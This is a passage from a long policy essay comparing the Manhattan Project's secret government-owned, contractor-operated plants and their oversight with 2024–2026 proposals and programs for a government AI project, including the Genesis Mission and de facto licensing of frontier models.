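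Even Army engineers sometimes did not know the purpose of their work. In November 1942 their Albuquerque office surveyed Jemez Springs, New Mexico, as a possible site for the bomb laboratory. Its report covered water, roads, housing and fuel but made no recommendation, because the office did not know what the site was for.

At Y-12, the Army gave operators a false explanation of their work, one version of which was that they were making a gasoline catalyst that would extend the range of bombers. The Army classified the story to make it more convincing. Most of the operators were young women, and Nichols believed that on average they had less than an eighth-grade education. He told Lawrence that they were producing more than the scientists Lawrence had brought from Berkeley. Lawrence didn't believe it and had his scientists try harder, but the operators still produced more. When a needle moved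 too far, an operator turned a knob as instructed and went back to her knitting, while a physicist would start wondering why it had moved.

The story is good evidence that people could run Y-12 without knowing what it made. But the operators could rely on simple instructions only because Lawrence's team had first started up each unit and learned how to run it.

Other decisions required people with access to more of the project. Oak Ridge could supply uranium at 80, 90 or 95 percent enrichment, and the grades differed in production cost and in their value in a bomb. To choose among them, the Army let a limited number of people carry information between Oak Ridge and Los Alamos.

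In June 1943, Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer made a written agreement limiting what Los Alamos and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago could share. The laboratories could exchange only information that would help the work at both. The agreement named the people who could take part and barred the exchange of some information about production piles, weapons and schedules. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person.

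### Who knew at DuPont and Carbide

About nine DuPont executives knew the purpose of the plutonium work when the company accepted the main contract. Its negotiators certainly knew the plutonium was for a weapon, because the 1943 memorandum discusses its military use and the amounts the government needed.

At Carbide, the evidence of knowledge about the bomb is clearest for Rafferty, Groves's main contact there. Gosling notes that on 1 June 1945 Rafferty and DuPont's Carpenter, along with executives from Tennessee Eastman and Westinghouse, attended a meeting of the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy. All four companies therefore had at least one senior person who knew about the bomb two months before Hiroshima. Felbeck and Currie, who dealt with Groves on the barrier, must also have known that K-25 was separating uranium isotopes, and they almost certainly knew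 why.

This knowledge helped DuPont's executives negotiate, because they knew what protection to ask for. Underhill, who negotiated for the University of California, at first did not know what the laboratory did.

### The price of secrecy

"Extreme secrecy has adversely affected speed, quality and assurance of performance," the 1943 memorandum states, "and will continue to do so." DuPont had an interest in recording every reason the plant might fail. But the Army and the University of Chicago were also parties to the memorandum, and the Army would probably not have accepted this sentence if its officers thought it was false.

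The memorandum gives no examples, but the causes are easy to imagine. A draftsman who does not know what a pipe will carry cannot notice that it is the wrong pipe, and workers may leave for better jobs if they do not know that their work is urgent. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson wrote in early 1945 that the project had had considerable trouble recruiting labor. Secrecy may also have contributed to the failure of the first magnets at Y-12, which had rust and dirt in their cooling systems. Engineers blamed the manufacturer's poor standards of cleanliness, but the manufacturer might have taken more care if it had known more about the magnets.

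Many scientists thought the damage was worse in research. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because the people who could have seen that enough uranium-235 was obtainable each had only part of the information. It is hard to believe that the whole delay was that long. Eighteen months before Hiroshima, K-25's engineers had only just settled on a usable barrier, and better communication among physicists would not by itself have given them one. But an earlier start might have produced a barrier sooner, so compartmentalization plausibly caused some delay.

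Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month. He compared working under the security policy to doing a difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back." In September 1945 Franck conceded that the Army officers had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but he said the secrecy had wasted talent and precious time.

### Groves's case, and the exception at Los Alamos

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security." He also thought it made people work better by keeping them on their own jobs. Nichols said a good scientist in peacetime might spend half his time keeping up with his field, but the Army wanted all his time spent on his assigned work. Nichols, Groves and Conant traveled between the sites, and when they saw people working at cross-purposes, they decided who should meet.

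Compartmentalization was reasonable for the plants, where most people had a defined task. It was weaker for research, where people can't always tell in advance which facts will help solve a problem. Groves, Nichols and Conant could connect only the people whose problems they noticed. The system also gave the Army more power over its contractors, because its senior officers could see what all the companies were doing. British officials complained that the Americans also used compartmentalization as an excuse to withhold information from them.

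The freer discussion that Oppenheimer won inside Los Alamos was an exception. The laboratory held colloquia on Tuesday nights for all the University of California's staff members. The Manhattan District said its basic policy was to give all employees the information they needed to do their work well and quickly.

In return, the scientists accepted tight control over contact with the outside world. Two fences surrounded the technical area, and employees could not receive visitors or take a vacation without permission. A rumor spread that the Army was secretly reading the mail. Groves had it investigated and found it false, but with the subject now in the open, Oppenheimer approved censorship, which began in December 1943.

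The exception did not cover the industrial plants. Nichols saw no reason to show Oppenheimer how Oak Ridge made its pump seals, since the seals did not affect the quality of the uranium he received.

### Who could check the spending

At first, the Army paid for the bomb with money Congress had already approved under general headings. Some came from the Corps of Engineers and some from a fund called "Expediting Production," which Patterson supervised.

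The Truman Committee, led by Senator Harry Truman of Missouri, looked for waste in the war program and posed the most serious threat of an outside investigation. It depended on publicity; according to a U.S. Senate history, Truman asked the public to report irregularities, newspapers covered the investigations, and thousands of people wrote in. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist reported that the committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. The Office of Censorship had the story withdrawn before it spread widely.

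The committee at one point decided to visit Pasco, near Hanford. According to Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), the War Department refused, and Stimson wrote to the committee about it. Nichols recalled that Roosevelt asked Truman to "lay off." Both accounts could be true, but Patterson was writing much closer to the events.

By early 1944 the project expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to hide without help from Congress. On 18 February Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, briefed three leaders of the House. In June Stimson, Bush and the War Department's budget officer briefed four senators. All seven legislators promised support, and the House leaders agreed to handle the money in committee without revealing its purpose. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the sum that Congress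 authorized in 1944 at $800 million and the number of legislators who knew at eight, though Nichols remembered six.

Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to satisfy. Patterson had already talked him out of a visit once. In February 1945 the War Department asked to move more money into "Expediting Production". Its officials told a House subcommittee that the project had spent $1.2 billion, more than half its eventual wartime cost, but refused to answer several other questions. On 24 February Patterson and Groves met Engel and two of his colleagues. Patterson told them he did not know the nature of the project himself. Engel had heard rumors of waste and said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

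The House was due to debate the money within days. Patterson suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads. Stimson and John Taber, another member of the Appropriations Committee, then promised Engel a visit to some of the project's installations, which persuaded him not to object on the House floor. In May, Groves and Nichols guided Engel, Taber and three other congressmen around Oak Ridge for two days. The congressmen went home convinced that the Army had spent the money well. No group of senators visited until after Japan's surrender.

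Engel, a congressman whose job was to examine such costs, asked about housing and roads, which had little to do with nuclear physics. The Army could have defended the housing costs fairly easily, because builders had competed for the work and a common type of house at Oak Ridge cost $6,691, but secrecy kept even these ordinary costs from him.

When outsiders complained, the Army investigated itself. One senator asked whether Los Alamos was destroying usable government property, and another asked whether it was discriminating in housing against employees of Spanish ancestry. The property turned out to be old furniture worth about $2,680. The housing complaint went to Groves, whose investigation found no discrimination, although Los Alamos enlarged some of its new houses for big families. The findings may have been right, but outsiders could not easily have checked them.

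The Army's auditors and the Comptroller General could still object to improper payments, but an auditor who did not know what a plant was for could hardly judge whether the plant needed a particular item.

### Did it keep the secret?

The Army found no evidence of German or Japanese espionage against the project during the war. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Aftergood, 2014) reports from the District's own history that the Army investigated more than 1,500 leaks, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, for example, several ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced their sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

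Soviet agents were much more successful. By February 1943 American investigators knew that employees at Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. The laboratory fired them, and the Army drafted some of them into posts where it could watch them. In Chicago, a Soviet agent trained as an engineer got technical information from several employees of the Metallurgical Laboratory before the FBI discovered him in April 1944.

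The worst losses were at Los Alamos. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, gave away secrets about the laboratory's work. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, learned much of the bomb's technical design there and was passing it to the Soviet Union by June 1945. American investigators discovered this espionage only after the war. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) notes that a page the Manhattan District had written in 1944 for its own history claimed that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out.

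Groves had wanted to examine every British scientist's security record himself, but the British objected that this would infringe their sovereignty, and he lost the argument. Nichols thought Groves would have questioned Fuchs's background. He might have, but he had also cleared Oppenheimer against the advice of people who worried about Oppenheimer's politics, so he was sometimes willing to accept a useful physicist with a suspicious record.

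The best-known spies were a soldier and a visiting scientist, so their cases are weak evidence of how well companies protected secrets. Nichols thought industry had kept secrets better than the scientists had, because its engineers, unlike scientists, had no wish to publish what they knew. In 1949 he visited Britain's unfinished gaseous diffusion plant and found its chief engineer, Christopher Hinton, struggling with the same seal and barrier problems that had troubled K-25. British scientists had seen the American plant during the war, but Hinton complained that the Americans had let in only physicists, who could not describe how to make the parts.

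Nichols's evidence is suggestive, but he had helped design this policy and was proud of it. He knew of no spies at Oak Ridge or Hanford, but added that this did not mean there were none. At least one Soviet agent, George Koval, had worked at Oak Ridge as an Army technician, and Russia honored him in 2007. Companies also held different secrets from universities. A physicist could explain a bomb design in a few pages, while making a good barrier took factory experience that was hard to write down.

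Compartmentalization probably limited what Fuchs could give away. He had worked on the theory of the diffusion plant, but Nichols doubted that he had helped the Soviet Union much with it, because he never saw how the barrier was made. He learned much more at Los Alamos. Open discussion there may have made that easier, but someone working on the bomb's design would have needed much of the information under any rules.

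### Cost-plus payment without outsiders

Because a fixed fee does not reward a contractor for saving money, the government needs other people to notice waste. Secrecy made this much harder at the bomb plants. Rival companies did not know the work existed, so they could not offer to do it for less. Workers who saw waste could not tell whether it had a purpose. Security staff checked about 370 newspapers for mentions of the project. Members of Congress got a guided tour after most of the money had been spent. Groves and his officers had to judge contractors they had chosen themselves, and they controlled most of the information anyone else would have needed to do the same.

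This does not prove that the Army wasted money. The congressmen who visited Oak Ridge thought it had not, but a two-day visit with Groves as their guide was a weak test of how the Army spent its money.

The best defense of the arrangement is that cost mattered less than time. DuPont said in the 1943 memorandum that it understood the main goals to be speed, reliable production and safety, with cost "secondary, though never to be left out of consideration." In April 1945, Groves predicted in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should be a decisive factor in ending the war sooner and saving American lives. A public inquiry into Hanford in 1943 could have alerted Germany to the plutonium program, and finding out whether money was being wasted would not have been worth that risk.

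This defense justifies hiding the purpose of the plants better than it justifies hiding what the Army paid for land and houses. It also weakened as the war went on. An American intelligence mission dispelled Allied fears of a German bomb in 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). By the time Engel demanded answers in February 1945, the Army still wanted to surprise Japan and keep its methods from the Soviet Union, but it was no longer racing Germany.

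Nichols did not think the wartime arrangement should continue in peacetime. He said the government might be able to hide a project costing tens of millions of dollars, but he doubted it could hide one costing hundreds of millions, and added that "you should not be permitted to."

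## What has been proposed for AI, and what exists by late 2026

Since 2024 several people have called for a Manhattan Project for AI, but most have said little about who would own the machines and who would run them. The US government has since started a science program that it compares to the Manhattan Project. It has also begun to control when companies can release their best models, though it does not own those models.

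Private frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable AI models on huge numbers of specialized chips, in data centers that they own or rent. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. In wartime terms, this is a contractor-owned, contractor-operated arrangement, except that the companies sell mostly to the public and to other businesses. A Manhattan Project for AI could change who owns the chips and the weights, who employs the researchers, or who pays.

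### Proposals since 2024

Much of the debate began with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all intellectual work. He thought companies could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies without government help, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what he expected to become the most powerful military weapon.

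Aschenbrenner suggested a joint venture between AI companies, cloud computing companies and the government, perhaps under a defense contract. He thought the government might nationalize the companies outright, but did not expect it to. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He left open who would own the equipment in this publicly funded consortium. He compared the companies' likely relationship with the Defense Department to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, but this doesn't settle the ownership question, because defense firms use both their own factories and government ones. Lockheed Martin assembles the F-35 fighter in a Fort Worth plant that the Air Force owns.

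Aschenbrenner saw one large difference between his version of the project and the nuclear program. Private companies help make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so he called his version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. DuPont handed over its plutonium at Hanford and had no part in using it, whereas a company in Aschenbrenner's joint venture might keep the finished weights.

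In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, quotes the recommendation as a sign that the government may want more control. The measures the commission proposed were closer to ordinary procurement. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Defense Department to give their supplies its highest priority rating. Groves also made a higher priority rating one of his first goals in 1942, but he was buying plants for the government, while the commission did not ask the government to own any data centers. "Acquire" could have meant that the government would buy the finished model, or only that some American company would have one.

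In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has advised the US government, examined how to protect a US superintelligence project from espionage and sabotage. The report is mainly a security plan, and it would apply whether the government or a company owned the chips, because both would need secure buildings and vetted staff.

Hastings-Woodhouse considered the most centralized version, in which the government brings all AGI development into a single project under its direct control. She took no position on whether this was likely or desirable, but proposed ways to make it safer. One was a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or block the training of each new model. Others included a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe and emergency pauses that technical staff could start themselves.

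She suggested that the government might create the project through the Defense Production Act, which lets the President control the distribution of scarce materials and compel companies to accept defense contracts. Without taking over any company, the government could make large training runs elsewhere practically impossible by directing chips to its own project. She noted that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

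The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country could not leave to oligarchs. Nationalization would settle who owns the computers and models but not who runs them. The government could make the staff federal employees or hire a company to manage the work under a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement like the one at Hanford.

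| Proposal | Owner of computers and models | Operator | Who pays | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Undecided | A joint venture of AI and cloud companies with the government | Congress | Consortium |
| US-China Commission, 2024 | Companies, unless the government bought the finished model | AI and cloud companies | Congress | Public funding, possibly purchase |
| Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | Undecided, but the government controls both | One central project | Presumably Congress | Government control; could be GOCO |
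| Ackerman, 2026 | The government | Undecided | The government, as owner | Nationalization; could become GOCO |

None of these proposals spells out a GOCO arrangement, though three of them could lead to one. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is mostly about urgency, scale and secrecy.

### What forecasters expected

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports how likely six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy thought a government AI project was. They met online for three hours in 2025, before the government had started any such program. The policy experts had experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory.

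The organizers asked about AI that lets a leading research team improve algorithms ten times faster. Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first such system, assuming it was built in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model. Hanford would have passed an equivalent test, because the Army ordered the plant and owned the plutonium.

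Participants first made their estimates alone. They then read one another's reasons, shared under pseudonyms, and looked at data on 35 past American innovations, grouped into five overlapping categories. The government had led 78 percent of the very expensive projects but only 23 percent of the past advances in AI. A simple model that weighted the five categories equally gave a 59 percent chance of a government-led project. After a discussion, participants' final estimates averaged 34 percent overall, 40 percent among the policy experts and 28 percent among the forecasters.

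The organizers also asked what form the project would take.

| Form of government-led project | Average estimate | Could it be GOCO? |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | Yes, if the government owns the laboratories |
| Single private contractor | 9% | No, because the work stays in a private laboratory |
| Single government laboratory | 4% | Yes |
| Nationalization midway | 4% | Yes, if a contractor runs the laboratory that finishes the work |
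| Legal compulsion of a private company | 3% | No, for the same reason as a private contractor |

The last column, which is not part of the workshop's results, shows that the likelihood of a GOCO project can't be determined from the estimates. The organizers counted Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy owns and a private partner operates, as a government laboratory. They also counted any group of two or more laboratories as a consortium, whoever owned them, and gave the Manhattan Project as an example. The chance of a GOCO project could therefore be anything from almost zero to 22 percent, the sum of the estimates for the three forms that could include one.

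Participants favored a consortium mainly because they thought the government would not want to pick one of several strong companies. Four of them considered a government laboratory unlikely because such laboratories were far behind industry in computing power and especially talent. Four thought the AI might arrive before the government had organized anything. Nationalization seemed politically unpopular, and one participant warned that employees might resign in protest. If the government led a project, they put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46 percent.

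These numbers are rough. Participants' average 90 percent confidence range for the main question ran from 11 to 61 percent, and the discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. On a similar but vaguer question, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a government project at only 13 percent. The workshop's most useful result is the participants' ranking of voluntary arrangements with companies as more likely than takeovers.

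### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" to speed up science with AI. It is not a project to build AGI. The Secretary of Energy runs a platform that combines the government's supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools. Researchers use it on problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors, and some of the projects concern national security. One aims to speed up weapons design, according to GovConWire.

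The Genesis Mission works largely through the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, and contractors operate all but one of them. Several of the laboratories began in the Manhattan Project. A partnership that includes the University of California has run Los Alamos since 2018, and a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the nonprofit Battelle has run Oak Ridge since 2000. The GOCO arrangement is therefore already part of the mission, but it covers the laboratories, not the frontier AI companies, which take part as partners and suppliers.

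Twenty-four organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy in December 2025, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). Such memorandums usually record an intention to cooperate without committing either side to spend money. In February 2026 the department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to organize the cooperation. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that by July the consortium included all 17 laboratories, five nuclear weapons sites and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies, which had promised more than $800 million in support. The nonprofit research institute RTI International administers the consortium through a Department of Energy intermediary called TechWerx.

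In October 2026 the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The chipmaker Nvidia promised $1 billion, its rival AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. The companies presumably value these credits at their own prices, which may be well above what the computing costs them.

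This reverses the flow of money in the wartime contracts. The Army repaid DuPont's costs at Hanford, while the AI companies give part of their product to the government's program at their own expense. The companies may hope that scientists who get used to their tools will become paying customers, an incentive DuPont did not have. Credits normally let people use a model while the company keeps the weights, so contributing them does not give the government ownership of the model.

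The government pays for other parts of the mission. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported commitments from more than 15 federal agencies. Trump's order had provided no money itself and depended on congressional appropriations. Reports have since said that the Department of Energy was diverting other research funds to Genesis. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, rejected those reports in an interview for Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

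### Who owns the machines

The Department of Energy owns its laboratories but not necessarily their newest computers. Oak Ridge is leasing a supercomputer called Lux under a partnership with AMD. According to one of the laboratory's directors in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026), the laboratory operates the machine and supplies the data, space, power and cooling. A contractor is thus running privately owned equipment at a government site, whereas at K-25, a few miles away, the government owned everything, including the pumps and the barrier.

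Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at the AI+Expo in Washington in May 2026 that the government would not design or build the biggest new machines, GovCIO Media reported. Leasing makes sense for equipment that becomes outdated quickly, because the laboratory can return it. But the government will lose the machine when the lease ends unless it renews the lease or buys the machine, a risk it avoided at the wartime plants by owning them.

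### What a research team signs

In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 research projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to GovConWire. Companies more often take part as partners, and Wilkinson found that more companies joined the teams than any other type of organization. The program funding the awards totaled $293 million, or about $1 million per project if all of it went to these teams. By October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297 projects.

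*Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contains the department's model contracts for the teams. An other-transaction agreement is exempt from many of the usual rules because it is legally neither a procurement contract nor a grant. The model terms apply to research teams that receive federal money, not to companies that donate credits. These terms differ from DuPont's at Hanford on almost every point.

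| Term | DuPont at Hanford | Genesis research team |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | All costs plus one dollar | In the milestone version, an agreed sum for each completed milestone; the team may have to pay part of the cost |
| Liability | The government protected DuPont against losses | The team protects the government against claims, as far as the law allows |
| Inventions | DuPont kept no patent rights | The team can keep the patent; the government gets a free license |
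| Secrecy | Few employees knew the purpose | The team does unclassified research and gets no classified information |
| Leaving | DuPont could leave nine months after the war | Either side can leave with 30 days' notice |

Paying by milestone works much like a fixed price. If curating a dataset or training a model costs more than expected, the team pays the difference. The department can also end the agreement if the team misses a deadline. A university might accept these terms for a $1 million project with a defined result. The department also offers a version that reimburses costs.

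The most striking reversal is on liability. A Genesis team has to cover claims that arise from its project, unless government employees were directly at fault or the claims are covered as allowable project costs. DuPont had insisted that the government cover such claims. Most Genesis projects are much less dangerous than a plutonium plant, but the clause would be a serious problem for a company building an AI system that could cause damage on a national scale.

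The government also keeps some power over the inventions it leaves to the teams. If a team does not put an invention to use, or if the public needs it for health or safety, the department can require the owner to license it to others. A team can lose its patent if it manufactures the product abroad without permission. Federal auditors have a right to see the project's records. Secrecy made this kind of access much harder during the war.

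### Control without ownership

The government gained more direct influence over frontier models in 2026 without buying or building any. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it let Anthropic restore them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

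Export controls normally restrict sending goods, software or technical information to foreigners. Companies offer AI models over the internet to customers worldwide, which may explain why an export rule could also take a model off the American market.

At Hanford, the Army set the goal, paid for the plant, owned the product and could veto DuPont's choices. In 2026 the government has only something like the veto, mainly over the release of models. AI companies decide what to train, pay for it and own the weights. They also bear the loss when the government delays a product, whereas DuPont recovered the cost of every delay. A company can still use an unreleased model internally or start training a stronger one, unless the government finds another way to stop it.

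None of this counts as a government-led project under the forecasting workshop's definition, which requires the government both to control development and to acquire the result. The organizers therefore excluded a case in which the President could halt a company's training run but never did, and another in which the law required companies to give the government a copy of certain models. Prerelease access gives the government less than either case, since it only lets the government examine a model that the company has already chosen to build.

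In November 2026 The Information reported that the Trump administration would not disclose details of how its AI testing framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without those details, the public cannot tell what tests a model has to pass or whether the government treats every company alike.

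## Does the arrangement carry over to AI?

The case for running AI development the way the Army ran Hanford or K-25 assumes that what made the wartime contracts work is also true of AI. It has seven premises:

1. The contractor had no business of its own in the product.
2. The government owned the plant and everything it made.
3. The science came from government-funded universities, and companies supplied the engineering.
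4. The project had a definite product and an end.
5. The Army had engineers who could judge its contractors.
6. The project could keep its work secret.
7. A promise to cover losses could take the place of profit.

If all seven premises hold for AI, the government could own the computers and model weights, hire a frontier AI company to run the work, repay its costs and expect good results. But several were only partly true in the 1940s. This sometimes helps the case for AI, because it means the arrangement can work without them.

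The premises are easiest to test on Anthropic, because it had to publish its finances before going public in November 2026. OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027.

### Customers DuPont never had

DuPont did not sell plutonium and had no plan to. Carbide was closer to the atomic business, but it had no other customers for enriched uranium. Neither company lost sales by letting the Army own the product.

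Anthropic depends on selling the product the government would want. It took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mainly from businesses, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If the government owned the company's best model, Anthropic would either lose it as a product or need the government's permission to sell it.

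At an AI company, the same researchers and chips would serve both the government and the public. Coca-Cola and Quaker Oats, which a defender of the wartime model could cite, ran ammunition plants without giving up their customers, but ammunition did not compete with soft drinks for the same specialists and machines.

Sales to the public also fund much of the research. If the government told Anthropic to stop selling, it would have to replace about $81 billion a year in revenue or accept a smaller research program. The Army never faced this problem because plutonium had no commercial market.

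### Weights are easier to copy than plutonium

Ownership was simple at Hanford because DuPont no longer had the plutonium once it handed it over. A company that hands over model weights can keep an identical copy, and the government would find it hard to verify that no copy remained. Legal title to the weights would therefore mean little unless the government also controlled every computer that had held them.

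Anthropic does not own most of the computers that would count as its plant. It relies on computing systems from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, the Milwaukee Sun reports, and Amazon and Google both hold stakes in the company worth more than $100 billion. Google is Anthropic's supplier, part-owner and competitor. Buying Anthropic would give the government a staff, some models and many contracts with other companies. The government would have to buy the computers separately to own them as it owned the Manhattan Project's reactors.

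Rivals can also learn from a model without stealing its weights. They can train a new model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that foreign adversaries can use distillation to extract what they need from the public models on which the Pentagon's systems rely, without breaking into the systems themselves. If a government owned the weights but let the company sell access, rivals could still copy some of what the government had paid for.

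The K-25 plant was much harder to copy than an AI model's weights, which work on any suitable computer once stolen. The plant depended on factory experience that Britain's engineers still lacked in 1949.

The government could respond by keeping its weights off the market and on computers that it guards. Security may be the best argument for a government site. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. But government ownership did not guarantee security during the war, when Fuchs passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

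### Two sets of experts

The government paid for most of the wartime science at Chicago, Columbia and Berkeley, then hired companies to build plants based on it. The division between science and industry was never complete, since Bakelite, a Carbide company, helped invent the K-25 barrier. But having both scientists and industrial engineers let the Army hear two informed opinions. When the Chicago scientists and DuPont disagreed about the number of fuel tubes, Army officers listened to both before deciding.

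Frontier AI companies do both the science and the engineering. The economist Sebastien Laye, in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), writes that most of the most prominent AI researchers have moved to a few commercial laboratories, and that nearly all the leading teams grew out of Google DeepMind or OpenAI. If one of these companies made a mistake while running a government plant, the government would have trouble finding a university laboratory experienced enough to notice it.

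The government could instead ask a rival to review an AI company's plans. Google's researchers could review Anthropic's, for example, much as three DuPont engineers helped review the plutonium project in 1942 before DuPont agreed to build it. The Army tolerated that conflict of interest. A rival AI company would have a worse one, because it would see its competitor's methods and might win the contract by writing a harsh review.

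Poneman, deputy secretary of energy from 2009 to 2014, describes in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* how the Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory helps competing companies design nuclear reactors. A separate team of laboratory scientists works with each company under a strict confidentiality agreement. A national laboratory could review AI companies in the same way, but only if its staff understood how frontier models are trained about as well as the companies' own researchers do.

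Expertise would also be a problem for the officials supervising the contract. Groves's officers could judge pumps, schedules and managers well, but they relied on Chicago for the physics, so the Army could only partly judge its contractors on its own. A government that hired one AI company would have no equivalent of Chicago, so it would have to judge more for itself than Groves did.

More supervisors would not be enough. By Poneman's count, some 14,000 federal officials supervise more than 95,000 contractor employees in the Energy Department's laboratories, or about seven employees per official. In June 1944 the Manhattan Project had more than 70 people for every member of the military, a ratio about ten times as high. Even with today's lower ratio, Poneman says only that the officials supervise the contractors "at least theoretically!"

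In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal argue that decades of hiring outsiders for technical work have left the government dependent on expensive consultants and less able to do the work or judge it. They want the government to own and run data centers and models alongside the private ones, and to regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities.

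This arrangement would be government-owned and government-operated, unlike the wartime model, but Sitaraman and Pascal's argument about staff also applies to a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) one. People who have built AI systems for the government could tell it when a contractor's design was poor or its price too high. Even a fairly small public laboratory could give the government some of the independent advice that Chicago gave the Army.

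The government would have difficulty hiring skilled staff for this work. Sitaraman and Pascal expect people with a sense of mission to work for less than consultants charge, and some would. But industry already paid much better than the government during the war, and today's AI companies can also offer shares. The Army avoided this problem by keeping DuPont's engineers on DuPont's payroll. That is a good reason to use a contractor for most of the work and public employees only to check it.

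### What would count as finished

Groves knew he was buying a certain number of kilograms of plutonium and uranium-235, and a working bomb. DuPont could leave the project once the war ended.

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that the main flaw in the comparison is that the Manhattan Project served one use, while AI is a general-purpose technology with value in countless fields. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They also reject the idea that AGI would be a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage simply by existing. If they are right, a government that built one excellent model in secret might gain less than a country that used ordinary models well.

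A general-purpose product is also hard to describe in a contract. People disagree about which model would count as AGI, so the government and the company could disagree about whether the company had delivered it.

DuPont's Hanford contract offers a partial solution, because it specified three reactors of a stated size but no quantity of plutonium. An AI contract could likewise specify the size of a data center and the amount of computing used in a training run, but not how capable the model must be. Alternatively, the government could set a test. Laye, in the Washington Examiner, favors testing whether an AI speeds up AI research tenfold, which is narrower than AGI and easier to check.

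But the company or a rival would immediately start on a stronger model. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the leaders of a government project need more than a plan to reach AGI first. They should decide from the start what they would do afterward, including how to avoid provoking an attack from a country that had fallen behind. They should also remain willing to give up on building AGI quickly if they find they cannot do it safely. None of the wartime contracts dealt with such questions, because contractors had no say in how the government used the bomb.

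The lack of an end date need not rule out a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) arrangement for AI. DuPont left on time, but the University of California and Union Carbide both stayed for decades, so a GOCO arrangement can continue indefinitely. Anyone drafting one for AI should assume it will and decide early how often other companies can compete to replace the operator.

### A secret project in a public company

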